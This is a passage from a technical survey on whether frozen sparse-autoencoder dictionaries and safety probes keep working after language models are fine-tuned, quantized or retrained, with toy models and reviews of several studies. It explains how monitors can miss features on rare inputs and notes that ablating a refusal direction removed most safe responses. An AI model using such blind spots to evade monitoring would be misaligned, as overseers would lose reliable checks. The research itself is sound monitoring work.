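$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(d_i \cdot h), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

and reconstructs every activation perfectly. Further training then adds a new feature that points along $-d_1$.

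| Feature 1 | New feature | Activation along $d_1$ | Latent $z_1$ | Squared error | Reading of feature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| absent | absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | correct |
| present | absent | 1 | 1 | 0 | correct |
| absent | present | −1 | 0 | 1 | correct |
| present | present | 0 | 0 | 0 | miss |

The dictionary leaves an error of 1 whenever the new feature is present without feature 1, even though latent 1 reads these inputs correctly. If the features are independent and feature 1 is present on 1% of inputs, this happens on 99% of the inputs with the new feature, so a handful of unlabelled examples would show that something has changed. On the other 1%, the two features cancel and latent 1 misses feature 1, as the frozen probe did, but the error is zero. (With graded values, some error remains if the new feature is stronger.) Retraining the dictionary would add $-d_1$ as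 a separate direction and remove the error, but latent 1 would still miss feature 1 when the two features cancel.

Now suppose that the new feature lies halfway between two existing directions instead, at $w = (d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$. When only the new feature is present, both latents equal $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, and the reconstruction is

$$\hat{h} = 0.71\,d_1 + 0.71\,d_2 = w$$

The error is exactly zero, but the latents' labels are wrong. If latent 1 stands for French, latent 2 for poetry, and the new feature is tax law, an analyst would interpret every text about tax law as French poetry. With a threshold of 1/2, both latents give false positives on every such text, even without co-activation.

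The new feature shows up only in how many latents are active and how strongly. The frozen dictionary uses two latents whose activations sum to 1.41, while a dictionary with a direction for $w$ would need only one latent with an activation of 1. Training penalises activity, so a retrained dictionary would tend to learn the new direction even though doing so couldn't lower the error.

Most new directions would fall between these two extremes. If the dictionary has one direction per dimension, a random new direction has positive dot products with about half of the dictionary's directions and negative ones with the rest. The dictionary then reconstructs about half of the new direction's squared length, but attributes it to the wrong features, and leaves the other half as error.

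### What an average error counts

Papers usually report explained variance, which averages the error over many inputs. Suppose a dictionary covers 1,000 dedicated features, each present on 1% of inputs, and the model adds a new feature in the direction opposite one of them. If the new feature is also present on 1% of inputs, the unexplained share of the variance rises from zero to 0.1%. If it is present on 0.01%, the share rises to only 0.001%, although the dictionary leaves the same large error on nearly every input that contains the feature.

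Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, derive the average cost of keeping an old dictionary, using a linear autoencoder as a simplified stand-in. It has no ReLU, and its $K$ directions are orthogonal and of length 1. Its reconstruction is $Ph$, where the matrix $P$ projects the activation onto the space that these directions span. If the activations of version $t$ of the network have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_t$, the mean squared error is $\mathrm{tr}[(I-P)\Sigma_t]$. The best projection, $P_t$, keeps the $K$ directions with the most variance. A frozen dictionary uses $P_0$ instead, and the extra error is what they call the staleness penalty:

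$$C_t = \mathrm{tr}\left[(P_t - P_0)\,\Sigma_t\right] \ge 0$$

They also show that the penalty depends on how far the best $K$-dimensional space has turned away from the old one. If $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_m$ are the variances along the principal directions of the new activations, and $\Theta_t$ contains the angles between the two spaces, then

$$(\lambda_K - \lambda_{K+1})\,\lVert \sin\Theta_t \rVert^2 \;\le\; C_t \;\le\; (\lambda_1 - \lambda_m)\,\lVert \sin\Theta_t \rVert^2$$

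The role of frequency becomes clear if we write the covariance in terms of features. For independent features, $\Sigma_t = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(f_j)\,w_j w_j^T$, so the error of the frozen dictionary is

$$\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(f_j)\,\lVert (I-P_0)\,w_j \rVert^2$$

A feature that equals $a$ on a fraction $p$ of inputs and zero otherwise has variance $a^2 p(1-p)$, so its weight in the average is roughly proportional to its frequency and to the square of its size. Losing a feature present on one input in 10,000 adds no more error than rotating an equally large feature, present on 1% of inputs, 6 degrees out of the dictionary's span.

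The staleness penalty can fail to reflect a rare feature at all. Suppose the dictionary covers $K$ features that are each present on 1% of inputs, and a new feature, orthogonal to all of them, appears on 0.1%. The frozen dictionary misses the new feature completely, but so does the best new dictionary of the same size, because every old feature accounts for more variance. The penalty is therefore zero, whereas a new feature on 5% of inputs would displace an old one in the new dictionary and give a penalty of about 0.04.

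Both toy cases above also have a staleness penalty of zero. The new feature lies in the space spanned by the old directions, and a linear autoencoder can use negative coefficients, so it reconstructs even the opposite feature exactly. In the first toy case, the error came entirely from the ReLU. The penalty measures whether the network has started to use new dimensions, but superposition puts new features into dimensions already in use.

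### From base models to chat models

The most common experiment takes a dictionary fitted to a base language model and applies it to a chat model trained further from that base. An early test in 2024 used middle layers of three such pairs. The researchers measured explained variance and loss recovered. To calculate loss recovered, they replaced each activation with its reconstruction and recorded how much worse the model then predicted text. A score of 100% means the predictions got no worse, and 0% means they got as bad as when the activation is set to zero. The arrows in the table go from the base model to the chat model, with the same dictionary used for both.

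| Model pair | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 98.7% → 98.9% | 68% → 61% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 96.6% → 97.6% | 74% → 59% |
| Gemma 2B | 95.6% → 25.3% | 78% → −1,499% |

The failure on Gemma was obvious, and the researchers traced it to an unusually large difference between the weights of the two models. On the other two pairs, loss recovered rose slightly, while explained variance fell by 7 and 15 percentage points. Dictionaries trained on the chat models themselves explained 69% and 76% of the variance, so the drop comes from a mismatch with the old dictionary, not from chat activations being harder to reconstruct.

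Loss recovered is a very lenient score because it is measured against setting a whole layer to zero, which is so destructive. In the Mistral chat model, that raised the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so one percentage point corresponds to nearly 0.09 nats (the unit of the loss). If a frozen dictionary lost a feature that matters on one token in 10,000, raising the loss by 5 nats each time, the score would fall by 0.006 percentage points. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also gives reason for caution. It compares ordinary dictionaries with baselines whose directions stay fixed throughout training. Their prediction losses were similar, although in one set of results the fixed directions explained at most 43% of the variance and the trained ones 81%.

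The 2024 figures exclude activations with extremely large norms, which mostly came from newlines and special tokens at the start of a text. The excluded activations made up about 0.2% of tokens in the two chat models. Including them lowered explained variance from 61% to 32% on the Mistral chat model and from 59% to −160% on the Qwen chat model. Because errors are squared, rare events can dominate the average if they are large enough, but a rare feature of ordinary size cannot. Here the average changed sharply because of start-of-text tokens, which few people would want to monitor.

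### Similar error, different latents

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the experiment on six pairs of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, at three depths each. They also separated the effect of the new model from that of new text. Moving the base dictionary from web text to chat conversations, still on the base model, increased unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. So most of the deterioration would have occurred without any model update, because the text changed.

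Galichin and colleagues then compared which latents were active in the base and chat models. They ran both models on the same web text and kept the tokens on which the two activations differed most (a cosine similarity below 0.9), which were 13% to 17% of tokens depending on depth. Each dictionary used 100 latents per token. The overlap between the two models' sets, measured as shared latents divided by all latents in either set, was between 0.1 and 0.5, so only 18 to 67 of the 100 latents were the same. They conclude that the features persist but that further training changes when they fire, a change they call feature drift.

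In the second toy case, the same observations have a different cause. The network learned a new feature, and the frozen dictionary reconstructed it well by activating two unrelated old latents. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the latents' names are right, although Galichin and colleagues rely on it to argue that low overlap must reflect a reallocation of existing features. Their reconstruction error is also large enough to contain new features. On the selected tokens, the squared error was 30% to 70% of the squared distance between the base and chat activations.

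Their case study of refusals has a similar problem. In Gemma-2-2B, they computed the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in the chat model, which earlier work had shown to control refusals. Their approximation of it, which combined the 64 latents that responded most to harmful prompts, had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction. Removing the approximation from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as removing the true direction did. A combination chosen from the base model's responses reached a similarity of 0.34 and left about 70% of responses safe.

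A similarity of 0.51 is about what one would expect from any dictionary of this size, whether or not its directions had anything to do with refusal. The dictionary had 65,536 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. If all of them were random, the 64 closest to the refusal direction would combine to a similarity of about 0.50. The interventions don't show whether chat training reuses old features for refusals either, because the base model's combination may have been weaker only because it was less similar to the true direction. Chat training may still reuse old features, but these results fit equally well with a new direction that the old latents happen to cover in part.

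*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same ambiguity in crosscoders. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once, with shared latent values but separate directions for each model. A latent whose direction has length zero in the base model looks like a concept that only the chat model has. Minder and colleagues found that many such latents in Gemma 2 2B were false discoveries, because the base model also contained the concept and the crosscoder rebuilt it there from other latents. They call this latent decoupling. In the second toy case, the dictionary also builds a concept from other latents, but that concept is new.

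After changing the training objective to reduce this problem, they still found latents specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and several refusal triggers. They used the same pair of models as the refusal study, at a nearby layer. If those latents are real, a dictionary fitted to the base model alone would lack them, and low reconstruction error would not reveal the gap.

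### Several updates in a row

Gupte and colleagues tested frozen dictionaries on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B over five generations of training. Each generation trained on about 5 million tokens of text written by the previous one, while a control line trained on the same amount of real text. The dictionary from generation 0 became steadily worse on the synthetic line relative to the control, and for Pythia this held for every dictionary size and design they tried. In Gemma, the early layer hardly changed, the middle layer developed a moderate gap, and the late layer developed a large one.

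Continuing to train the dictionary on each new generation removed most of the gap in reconstruction error. To check the latents themselves, the researchers trained classifiers for 35 tasks, such as recognising a profession or a programming language, on all latents or on only the best one, two or five. In Pythia, accuracy stayed close to the control when the classifiers used all latents but was lower when they used only the best few, and adapting the dictionary did not reverse this loss. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind after adaptation.

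They explain the difference with a rotation. Turning two directions by 45 degrees within their plane leaves a linear reconstruction unchanged, but it spreads a signal that was in one latent over two, at 0.71 each. A classifier that reads only one of these latents loses part of the signal, while one that reads both loses nothing. This is the same as the second toy case, except that the feature is old rather than new, and it doesn't require features to share dimensions. The results therefore show that names can deteriorate after the error has recovered, but they are not evidence of superposition.

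The control line was updated just as often, so comparing against it also removes the effect of ordinary further training on a dictionary. This isolates the effect of synthetic text, but the published gaps understate the total change whenever the control has deteriorated too. Gupte and colleagues trained each line only once, and by the fifth generation Pythia's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 2.13 times the control's. Few developers would deploy such an update. Gupte and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that training a model on its own output erodes the rare parts of what it has learned, and those parts contribute least to the average error.

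Reinforcement learning seems to change less, at least by the measures in use. *SAEPO* (2026), which uses a frozen dictionary to guide such training, tested the dictionary on Qwen3-1.7B before and after. On identical mathematics and code texts, 94.3% to 97.1% of the 1,000 most frequent latents remained among the 1,000 most frequent. This count leaves out rarer latents, and a latent can stay in the top 1,000 while firing on different inputs. When the whole pentagon rotated by 72 degrees, for instance, each probe read its neighbour's feature at an unchanged rate, so a count like this one would have shown complete stability.

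In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on pooled activations from a base model and all its later checkpoints, so that it would not miss directions that appear late in training. Across 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they found that only about ten latents changed substantially, mostly ones for formatting such as step breaks. The largest change was 0.013 in an early layer and 0.060 in a late one.

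However, they measured change as the difference in a latent's average value over all examples, so this measure also gives more weight to frequent latents. A latent that had a value of 1 on 1% of examples and then vanished would change by only 0.01. The finding that ten latents account for most of the change therefore partly reflects how often latents are active. A feature that appears late and rarely may also never get a direction in the pooled dictionary, because it contributes so little to the error that the dictionary is trained to minimise.

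### Pretraining checkpoints

Directions move much further during pretraining. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and matched latents by the tokens on which they fired. They found about 50 latents in each model that persisted through most of training. After 1,000 of 143,000 steps, these latents already fired on much the same tokens as at the end, but their directions had almost nothing in common with their final directions.

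To see how much the directions matter, the researchers put only these latents' directions from step 1,000 back into the final dictionaries. The loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger. Deleting the same latents raised it by 0.90 and 0.52, so using the old directions was no better than removing the latents. Replacing only the weights that determine when a latent fires raised the loss less, by 0.58 and 0.44.

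*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies weights instead of activations. The researchers tracked the output matrix, which turns the last activation into word predictions. They fitted one dictionary to all checkpoints at once, with separate directions for each checkpoint. In the Pythia models, the matrix reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining.

In both studies, the features could have moved without sharing more dimensions than before, as in the rotated toy models. A dictionary from such an early checkpoint would probably fail so badly on the final model that any average score would show it. The updates that matter for a deployed readout come much later, when changes are smaller and less likely to show up in an average.

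### Results by feature frequency

Two of these lines of work separate common from rare latents, and their results point in opposite directions. Stecher and colleagues divided the latents at step 1,000 into four groups by how widely they fired. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the latents in the broadest group survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% in the narrowest. But they counted a latent only if it fired on at least 0.5% of tokens, so the comparison leaves out much rarer features, such as one present on one input in 10,000.

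Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, found that rare latents survived pruning better than frequent ones. They set some of a model's weights to zero, trained new dictionaries on the pruned model, and looked for directions that matched those in the old dictionaries. After they removed the smallest 30% of weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. They suggest that frequent features are easier to damage because they depend on heavily shared weights.

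The matches may instead be an artifact of how the dictionaries were trained. When Borobia and colleagues trained two dictionaries on the same model from different random starting weights, fewer than 4% of latents matched, but 50% to 80% matched between the original and a lightly pruned model. A pruned model can't be more similar to the original than the original is to itself, so the higher match rate probably comes from something else the two dictionaries shared, most likely their starting weights. Latents that rarely fire receive few updates during training, so they would stay close to where they started and match regardless of what happened to the network.

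Borobia and colleagues also applied a published dictionary, unchanged, to pruned models. On Gemma 3 1B with half its weights removed by a method called Wanda, the dictionary's unexplained variance rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, and the average number of active latents stayed at about 11. They take this to mean that existing dictionaries remain usable at this level of pruning. But the pruned model could hardly predict text, with its perplexity on Wikipedia text up from 64 to about 34,000. In the comparison with retrained dictionaries, only 31% of all latents in this model had a match, and under 1% of the most frequent fifth did. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary's latents keep their meaning.

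Both breakdowns compare dictionaries trained anew on each version of the network. None of the studies of frozen dictionaries described here breaks down its errors by feature frequency, so a stable average in those studies limits what can have happened to common features but is very little evidence about rare ones. With real activations, such a breakdown would have to estimate feature frequency from the latents' firing rates, which are unreliable if the latents no longer match their names. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) avoids this problem by using synthetic data with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. It groups the features into fifths by frequency and reports how many in each fifth the dictionary found and how accurately the latents detect them, two measures that can disagree. Researchers could run the same test on a frozen dictionary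 by moving the feature directions after fitting it.

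## What happened to frozen probes when language models were updated

Unlike a dictionary, a probe comes with labelled examples, so researchers can run it on an updated model and count its mistakes. Results have varied widely. Some frozen probes lost nothing, nearly half of those in the largest test lost at least 0.05 AUROC after fine-tuning, and in one set of small models every probe fell to near chance. In many of these cases, a single map from the new activations back to the old ones restored the lost accuracy. This is evidence that the loss did not come from features coming to share a dimension, because no such map could separate them again.

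### Four tasks and twelve updates

Duan ran the largest test, on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained probes for four tasks: recognising harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse (as opposed to safe requests that merely look unsafe). Each probe used the activation at the prompt's last token in one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions of each on overlapping subsamples of the data.

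Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory and compute to run. The other seven used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them, called an adapter. One adapter taught the model to follow general instructions, one to refuse, and one to rewrite text without personal data. Duan tested each adapter twice, first as a separate component and then merged into the weights. The seventh LoRA update, QLoRA, trained a refusal adapter on a quantized model. Three forms of quantization were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, task, update, layer and subsample.

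| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Drop of at least 0.05 | AUROC below 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning clearly did more damage than quantization, but there is less independent evidence for this than the number of cells suggests. Merged adapters gave almost exactly the same results as separate ones, so there were only four distinct adapters per model, or eight training runs in all. Duan's confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat the cells as independent. As a partial check, Duan trained the refusal adapter with three random seeds, and the median changes stayed within 0.024 of one another.

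The differences between tasks were just as large. The next table covers all updates, with 630 cells per task.

| Task | Median AUROC before | Median change | Separation lost | Drop of at least 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 31% | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 12% | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 12% | 21% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8% |

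Part of this spread comes from the AUROC scale. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, AUROC equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $d'$ is the distance between the two mean scores in standard deviations. The fourth column uses this formula to convert the medians into a loss of separation. A drop of 0.05 in AUROC corresponds to a 19% loss of separation for a probe that starts at 0.848 and about 35% for one that starts at 0.993. Measured by separation, the probes for harmful requests and for high-stakes situations lost about the same amount, but the personal-data probes still lost much more than the others.

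All but 16 of the 768 large drops came after fine-tuning, so at least 82% of the fine-tuned cells for personal data had a large drop, compared with at most 12% for refusal. The adapter that taught the models to remove personal data probably changed the features the personal-data probes depend on, but it was used in only two of the seven fine-tuning conditions, and at least 74% of the personal-data cells in the other five also had a large drop. Duan suggests, though nobody has tested it, that a property as narrow as personal data may lie along directions with little variance, which fine-tuning displaces more easily. A probe needs large weights to separate classes along such a direction, and large weights amplify any displacement.

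### Three studies with the same prompts

Duan's refusal task used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. One safe prompt, for example, asks how to kill a Python process. Two other studies trained probes on XSTest, but their results conflict on how well the probes work after the model is updated.

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied each probe to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model. Each test used types of prompt that were not in the probe's training data.

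| Base model | Probe on the base model | Reasoning model, frozen | Reasoning model, refit | Chat model, frozen | Chat model, refit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

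A frozen probe's AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 from its score on the base model. The margins of error are about 0.01 to 0.04, so a moderate loss is possible in some pairs. However, results were similar on a second set of 2,474 prompts from other sources, with changes from −0.015 to +0.053.

The frozen probes were nevertheless out of date. On every successor, a refit probe scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher. Later training had made safe and unsafe prompts easier to tell apart, which roughly offset the frozen probe's poorer fit. Comparing only the frozen probe's scores before and after the update would have missed the mismatch.

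The same gain helps explain why the direction from safe to unsafe prompts could turn by up to 35° with so little effect. If the Llama reasoning model had lost as much separation as a 35° rotation implies, its AUROC would have fallen from 0.930 to 0.886, only 0.022 below the base model's score. The actual AUROC was 0.897, perhaps because part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe. Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and in the reasoning models these turned about as much as the safety direction.

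Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, using only 256 or 512 examples. On XSTest, the AUROC of frozen probes, averaged over six layers, fell by 8.0 to 9.8 points on the smaller model and 4.8 to 8.1 on the larger one (a point is 0.01). Quantization alone lowered it by 2.3 to 3.6 points on the smaller model and at most 0.3 on the larger.

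Their results also cast doubt on Duan's conclusion that fine-tuning a quantized model is especially harmful. When both were trained on the same refusal data, QLoRA was sometimes worse than LoRA and sometimes better. Duan compared a QLoRA adapter for refusals with an average over three LoRA adapters, only one of which taught refusals. The higher failure rate for QLoRA may therefore come from the refusal training rather than the quantization.

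### Near chance after 1,500 steps

Dingeto (2026) reports the worst failure in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a paper mainly about checking written explanations of activations. Dingeto fitted probes to models partway through training, then trained the models for up to 1,500 more steps. By then the old probes were near chance for all three random seeds. The models had at most 160 million parameters, far fewer than those in the other studies.

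Dingeto also applied probes to separately trained models, and all six combinations failed. This is unsurprising, because there is no reason to expect networks that start from different random weights to use the same directions. The three failures within a single run are more informative, because in those cases a probe that had worked stopped working as the same network changed.

### Why the results differ

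The size of the update explains some of the variation. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested four models, one for each base model, that had been trained further by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, and the probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002, as expected when a model barely changes. But probes also kept working after distillation, which moved activations much further, to similarities between 0.79 and 0.96. In Bakker and Louizos's models, training on a few hundred refusal examples was enough to cause losses of 5 to 10 points.

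The choice of property probably matters more. Tsatsos tested only XSTest, and Duan's XSTest probes were also the most stable of the four kinds. If Duan had tested only XSTest, frozen probes would have looked fairly safe there too. This does not explain Bakker and Louizos's losses on XSTest. They report averages over layers while Duan counts large drops, and the two teams used different refusal data, but neither difference obviously explains the gap.

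Layer choice is a less likely explanation. Tsatsos selected layers that worked well on the base model, which might have favoured stable ones. But the largest loss was 0.030 in a separate check of every layer, which used a simpler probe based only on the difference between the class averages.

The position and format of the text could matter more. Duan's probes used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer. Fine-tuning on answers may well change what the model computes there. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens and used plain text, even for chat models. A developer who monitors real conversations might therefore see larger changes than Tsatsos did. In a small comparison by Duan, probes on the model's response lost 0.082 AUROC, while probes on the prompt lost 0.030.

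The losses are partly predictable. Duan trained a model to predict the change in AUROC from information available before the update, such as the task, the layer, the kind of update and the probe's original accuracy. When Duan held out one family of updates at a time, the predicted and actual losses had an average rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. A developer can use such a predictor to decide which probes to check first, but it does not identify what changed inside the network.

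### Changes that one map can undo

Suppose that an update changes every activation in the same way, by an invertible matrix $A$ and a shift $b$:

$$h' = Ah + b$$

The old activation is then $A^{-1}(h' - b)$, and a frozen probe applied to it gives exactly its old score. This works for every input, including rare ones. Rotations, shifts, stretching and shearing are all special cases. In practice nobody knows $A$ and $b$, so one runs the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts and looks for a matrix $R$ and a vector $r$ that make the average of

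$$\lVert Rh' + r - h \rVert^2$$

as small as possible. This is realignment. It leaves the probe alone and maps the new activations back to where the probe expects them.

Sharing a dimension is different because it merges activations that used to be distinct. Once two features that each had their own dimension become an opposite pair, an input with both has the same activation as an input with neither. A map gives that activation only one output, so it must be wrong for at least one of the two inputs.

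The best linear map does not improve the ranking either because, like refitting, it only rescales and shifts the frozen probe's score. If an opposite pair caused a drop in AUROC, realignment would not remove it.

A large drop would also require the two features to occur together often. If the features are independent and the probe was perfect before, a new feature in the opposite direction must be present on about 11% of inputs to lower AUROC by 0.05. A successful realignment can therefore rule out this kind of sharing as the cause of a large drop on the test set, but it provides little evidence about rare combinations of features.

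Even when realignment succeeds, the overlaps between features may have changed, because shearing is invertible and changes them. An invertible matrix does preserve which combinations of features cancel. If it acts on five feature directions arranged in a pentagon, they may end up unevenly spaced, but there are still five of them in two dimensions, and any two inputs that had different activations before still do.

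### How well realignment worked

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, with one map for each model, update and layer. The prompts used to fit the maps did not overlap with the test prompts. In 105 cells the frozen probe had not degraded enough to need repair, and in the other 111 realignment was enough to repair it. The controls were random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations, and both made the scores much worse.

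A cell counted as repaired if the probe regained at least half of the lost AUROC or scored above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.99 to 0.89 would pass by recovering to 0.94. But in the two tasks with the most repairs, which supplied 78 of the 111, realigned probes returned to roughly their pre-update scores. Probes for personal data reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and those for harmful requests reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Most of the visible damage in these cells therefore came from changes that a single map can undo, not from features merging into a shared dimension.

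This leaves room for errors on rare combinations. Suppose a new feature still hides the monitored one whenever both are present, and this affects 1% of the positives. Duan's test sets had at most about 150 positives, so that would be one or two examples. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.855, the score would fall by about 0.004, well within the variation between the repaired scores. A probe could therefore meet a much stricter standard than Duan's and still fail to detect the monitored feature every time the two occur together.

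The map is also least reliable for rare features. Dingeto fitted maps to about 7,000 pairs of activations, and a feature present on one prompt in 10,000 has an even chance of not appearing in a sample that size. Frequent features then determine the map, which may put the rare feature's direction in the wrong place even if an exact inverse exists.

Dingeto's maps restored the original performance in all nine cases, six between separately trained models and three after continued training. Dingeto then tried simpler maps on three cases, only one of which involved continued training. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Adding a non-rotational change in only 16 to 64 dimensions recovered nearly all of it.

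A rotation leaves every overlap unchanged. If a rotation cannot fully undo the change, the further training has probably also stretched or sheared the activations, which does alter overlaps. Dingeto's result is therefore indirect evidence that overlaps changed during training. But an affine map (a matrix plus a shift) restored the probe's accuracy, so the features the probe depended on had not lost their separate dimensions. The evidence from continued training rests on one small model.

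Bakker and Louizos provide a second indication that updates do more than rotate activations, although they ran their experiment for a different purpose. Their anchored probes use only the angles between an activation and the activations of a fixed set of reference prompts, called anchors. If an update rotated all activations about the origin, recomputing the anchors with the new model would give the same angles as before, so the rotation could not affect the probe.

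On Qwen2.5-7B, single-layer anchored probes lost 6.5 to 13.0 points when the anchors came from the old model. Recomputing the anchors roughly halved the loss, to between 3.3 and 6.7 points. On Qwen2.5-3B, recomputing them helped after LoRA but hardly at all after QLoRA. A rotation common to all inputs may therefore explain part of the damage, but the rest must come from something that changes angles, such as a shift, a stretch, or a change that differs between inputs. Superposition is one possibility, but these figures are not enough to distinguish it from the others.

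Bakker and Louizos got much better results from anchored probes that combined six layers. Without realignment, these probes lost 3.3 to 4.2 points on the smaller model and at most 1.2 on the larger. Recomputing the anchors did not help, and after 512 training examples it often made the probes worse. Their robustness may come from errors that differ between layers and partly average out, since it cannot come from cancelling a rotation.

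### What refit probes add

If a map restores an old probe, or a new probe works equally well, the new activations still contain the property in linear form. In 42 cells where Duan trained new probes, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Tsatsos's refit probes scored higher on every successor than the original probe had scored on the base model. If the harmfulness feature had begun to share its dimension with features that often accompany it, the refit probes should have become worse.

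In Ravulapalli and Chadha's reinforcement-learning experiment, unlike the others, new classifiers also became less accurate at later checkpoints. Interference from features that now share dimensions could cause this. But the network may equally have stopped computing part of the information, or begun to store it in a form that a linear classifier cannot use.

Dingeto deliberately produced such a loss of probe accuracy by a method with no obvious connection to superposition. An extra training objective pulled each activation towards a reconstruction that omitted part of its content. Freshly trained probes became less accurate because the activations varied less, and no map could repair them, although the model predicted text as well as before. A drop in a refit probe's accuracy is therefore a reason to suspect superposition, but it can have other causes, any of which may leave the language-modelling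 loss unchanged.

### Inputs that the new training data leave out

These comparisons do not test one weakness of refitting. Developers usually refit a probe on the data at hand, which after fine-tuning may be the same kind of text the model was fine-tuned on. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, examined what happens to other kinds of input.

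Luo and colleagues trained small transformers, with 12.6 million parameters, on sequences from an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts from one hidden symbol. Every symbol expands into two, and after four rounds there are 16 visible tokens. In the main experiment, each of the 24 symbols had six possible expansions, or rules, at every level. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on sequences that used only three of the six rules.

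At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a new linear probe to identify a hidden symbol from the activations. The training examples contained only kept rules, while in the test examples the symbol expanded according to a deleted rule. High accuracy therefore meant that the network still represented both versions of the symbol in the same way. Although these probes were refitted rather than frozen, they too had to work on inputs that were absent when they were fitted.

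The networks soon stopped generating sequences with deleted rules, while the probes remained almost perfectly accurate. The probes' accuracy fell towards chance only after orders of magnitude more training. Around the same time, the networks became worse at predicting what came next from deleted rules that appeared earlier in a sequence. The networks were losing the ability to interpret these inputs, so the drop in probe accuracy was evidently not just due to a change of coordinates that the later layers had adapted to.

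Random noise in training appears to cause the slow loss. When Luo and colleagues changed the learning rate, the time until the networks stopped generating deleted rules was inversely proportional to the rate, as expected from a steady push. The time until the probes failed was inversely proportional to the square of the rate, as expected from accumulated random steps, so the probes would last four times as long at half the learning rate. The probes failed on the same schedule when Luo and colleagues modified the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. A penalty that kept the weights close to their original values delayed the failure, and a strong enough penalty prevented it for the whole run.

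In the additive model, the simplest description is that the value $f_i$ changed. The feature for a symbol used to respond to all six expansions and now responds properly to only three, though its direction and every overlap could be unchanged. A probe tested only on kept rules might appear to work, just as it might when a rare co-activation is missing from the test set. But the cause would be different, and realignment fitted on kept rules would probably not help.

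It is unclear how soon this could affect a deployed model. The researchers found a similar delay in a transformer trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French in well under 100 steps, but its representation of French began to deteriorate only after about 100. They saw the two stages only in some cases in code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, as in Bakker and Louizos's experiment, leaves little time for random steps to accumulate, so the losses in that experiment more likely came from what the models learned.

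### The missing measurement

None of the experiments above measured overlap between feature directions before and after an update, so they are not direct evidence that features in a language model moved into or out of superposition. Duan describes the study of frozen monitors as behavioural and makes no claim about which internal directions moved. Dingeto's maps imply that some dot products changed, but not which features were involved. Luo and colleagues compared the network's responses to different versions of one symbol, not the directions of different symbols.

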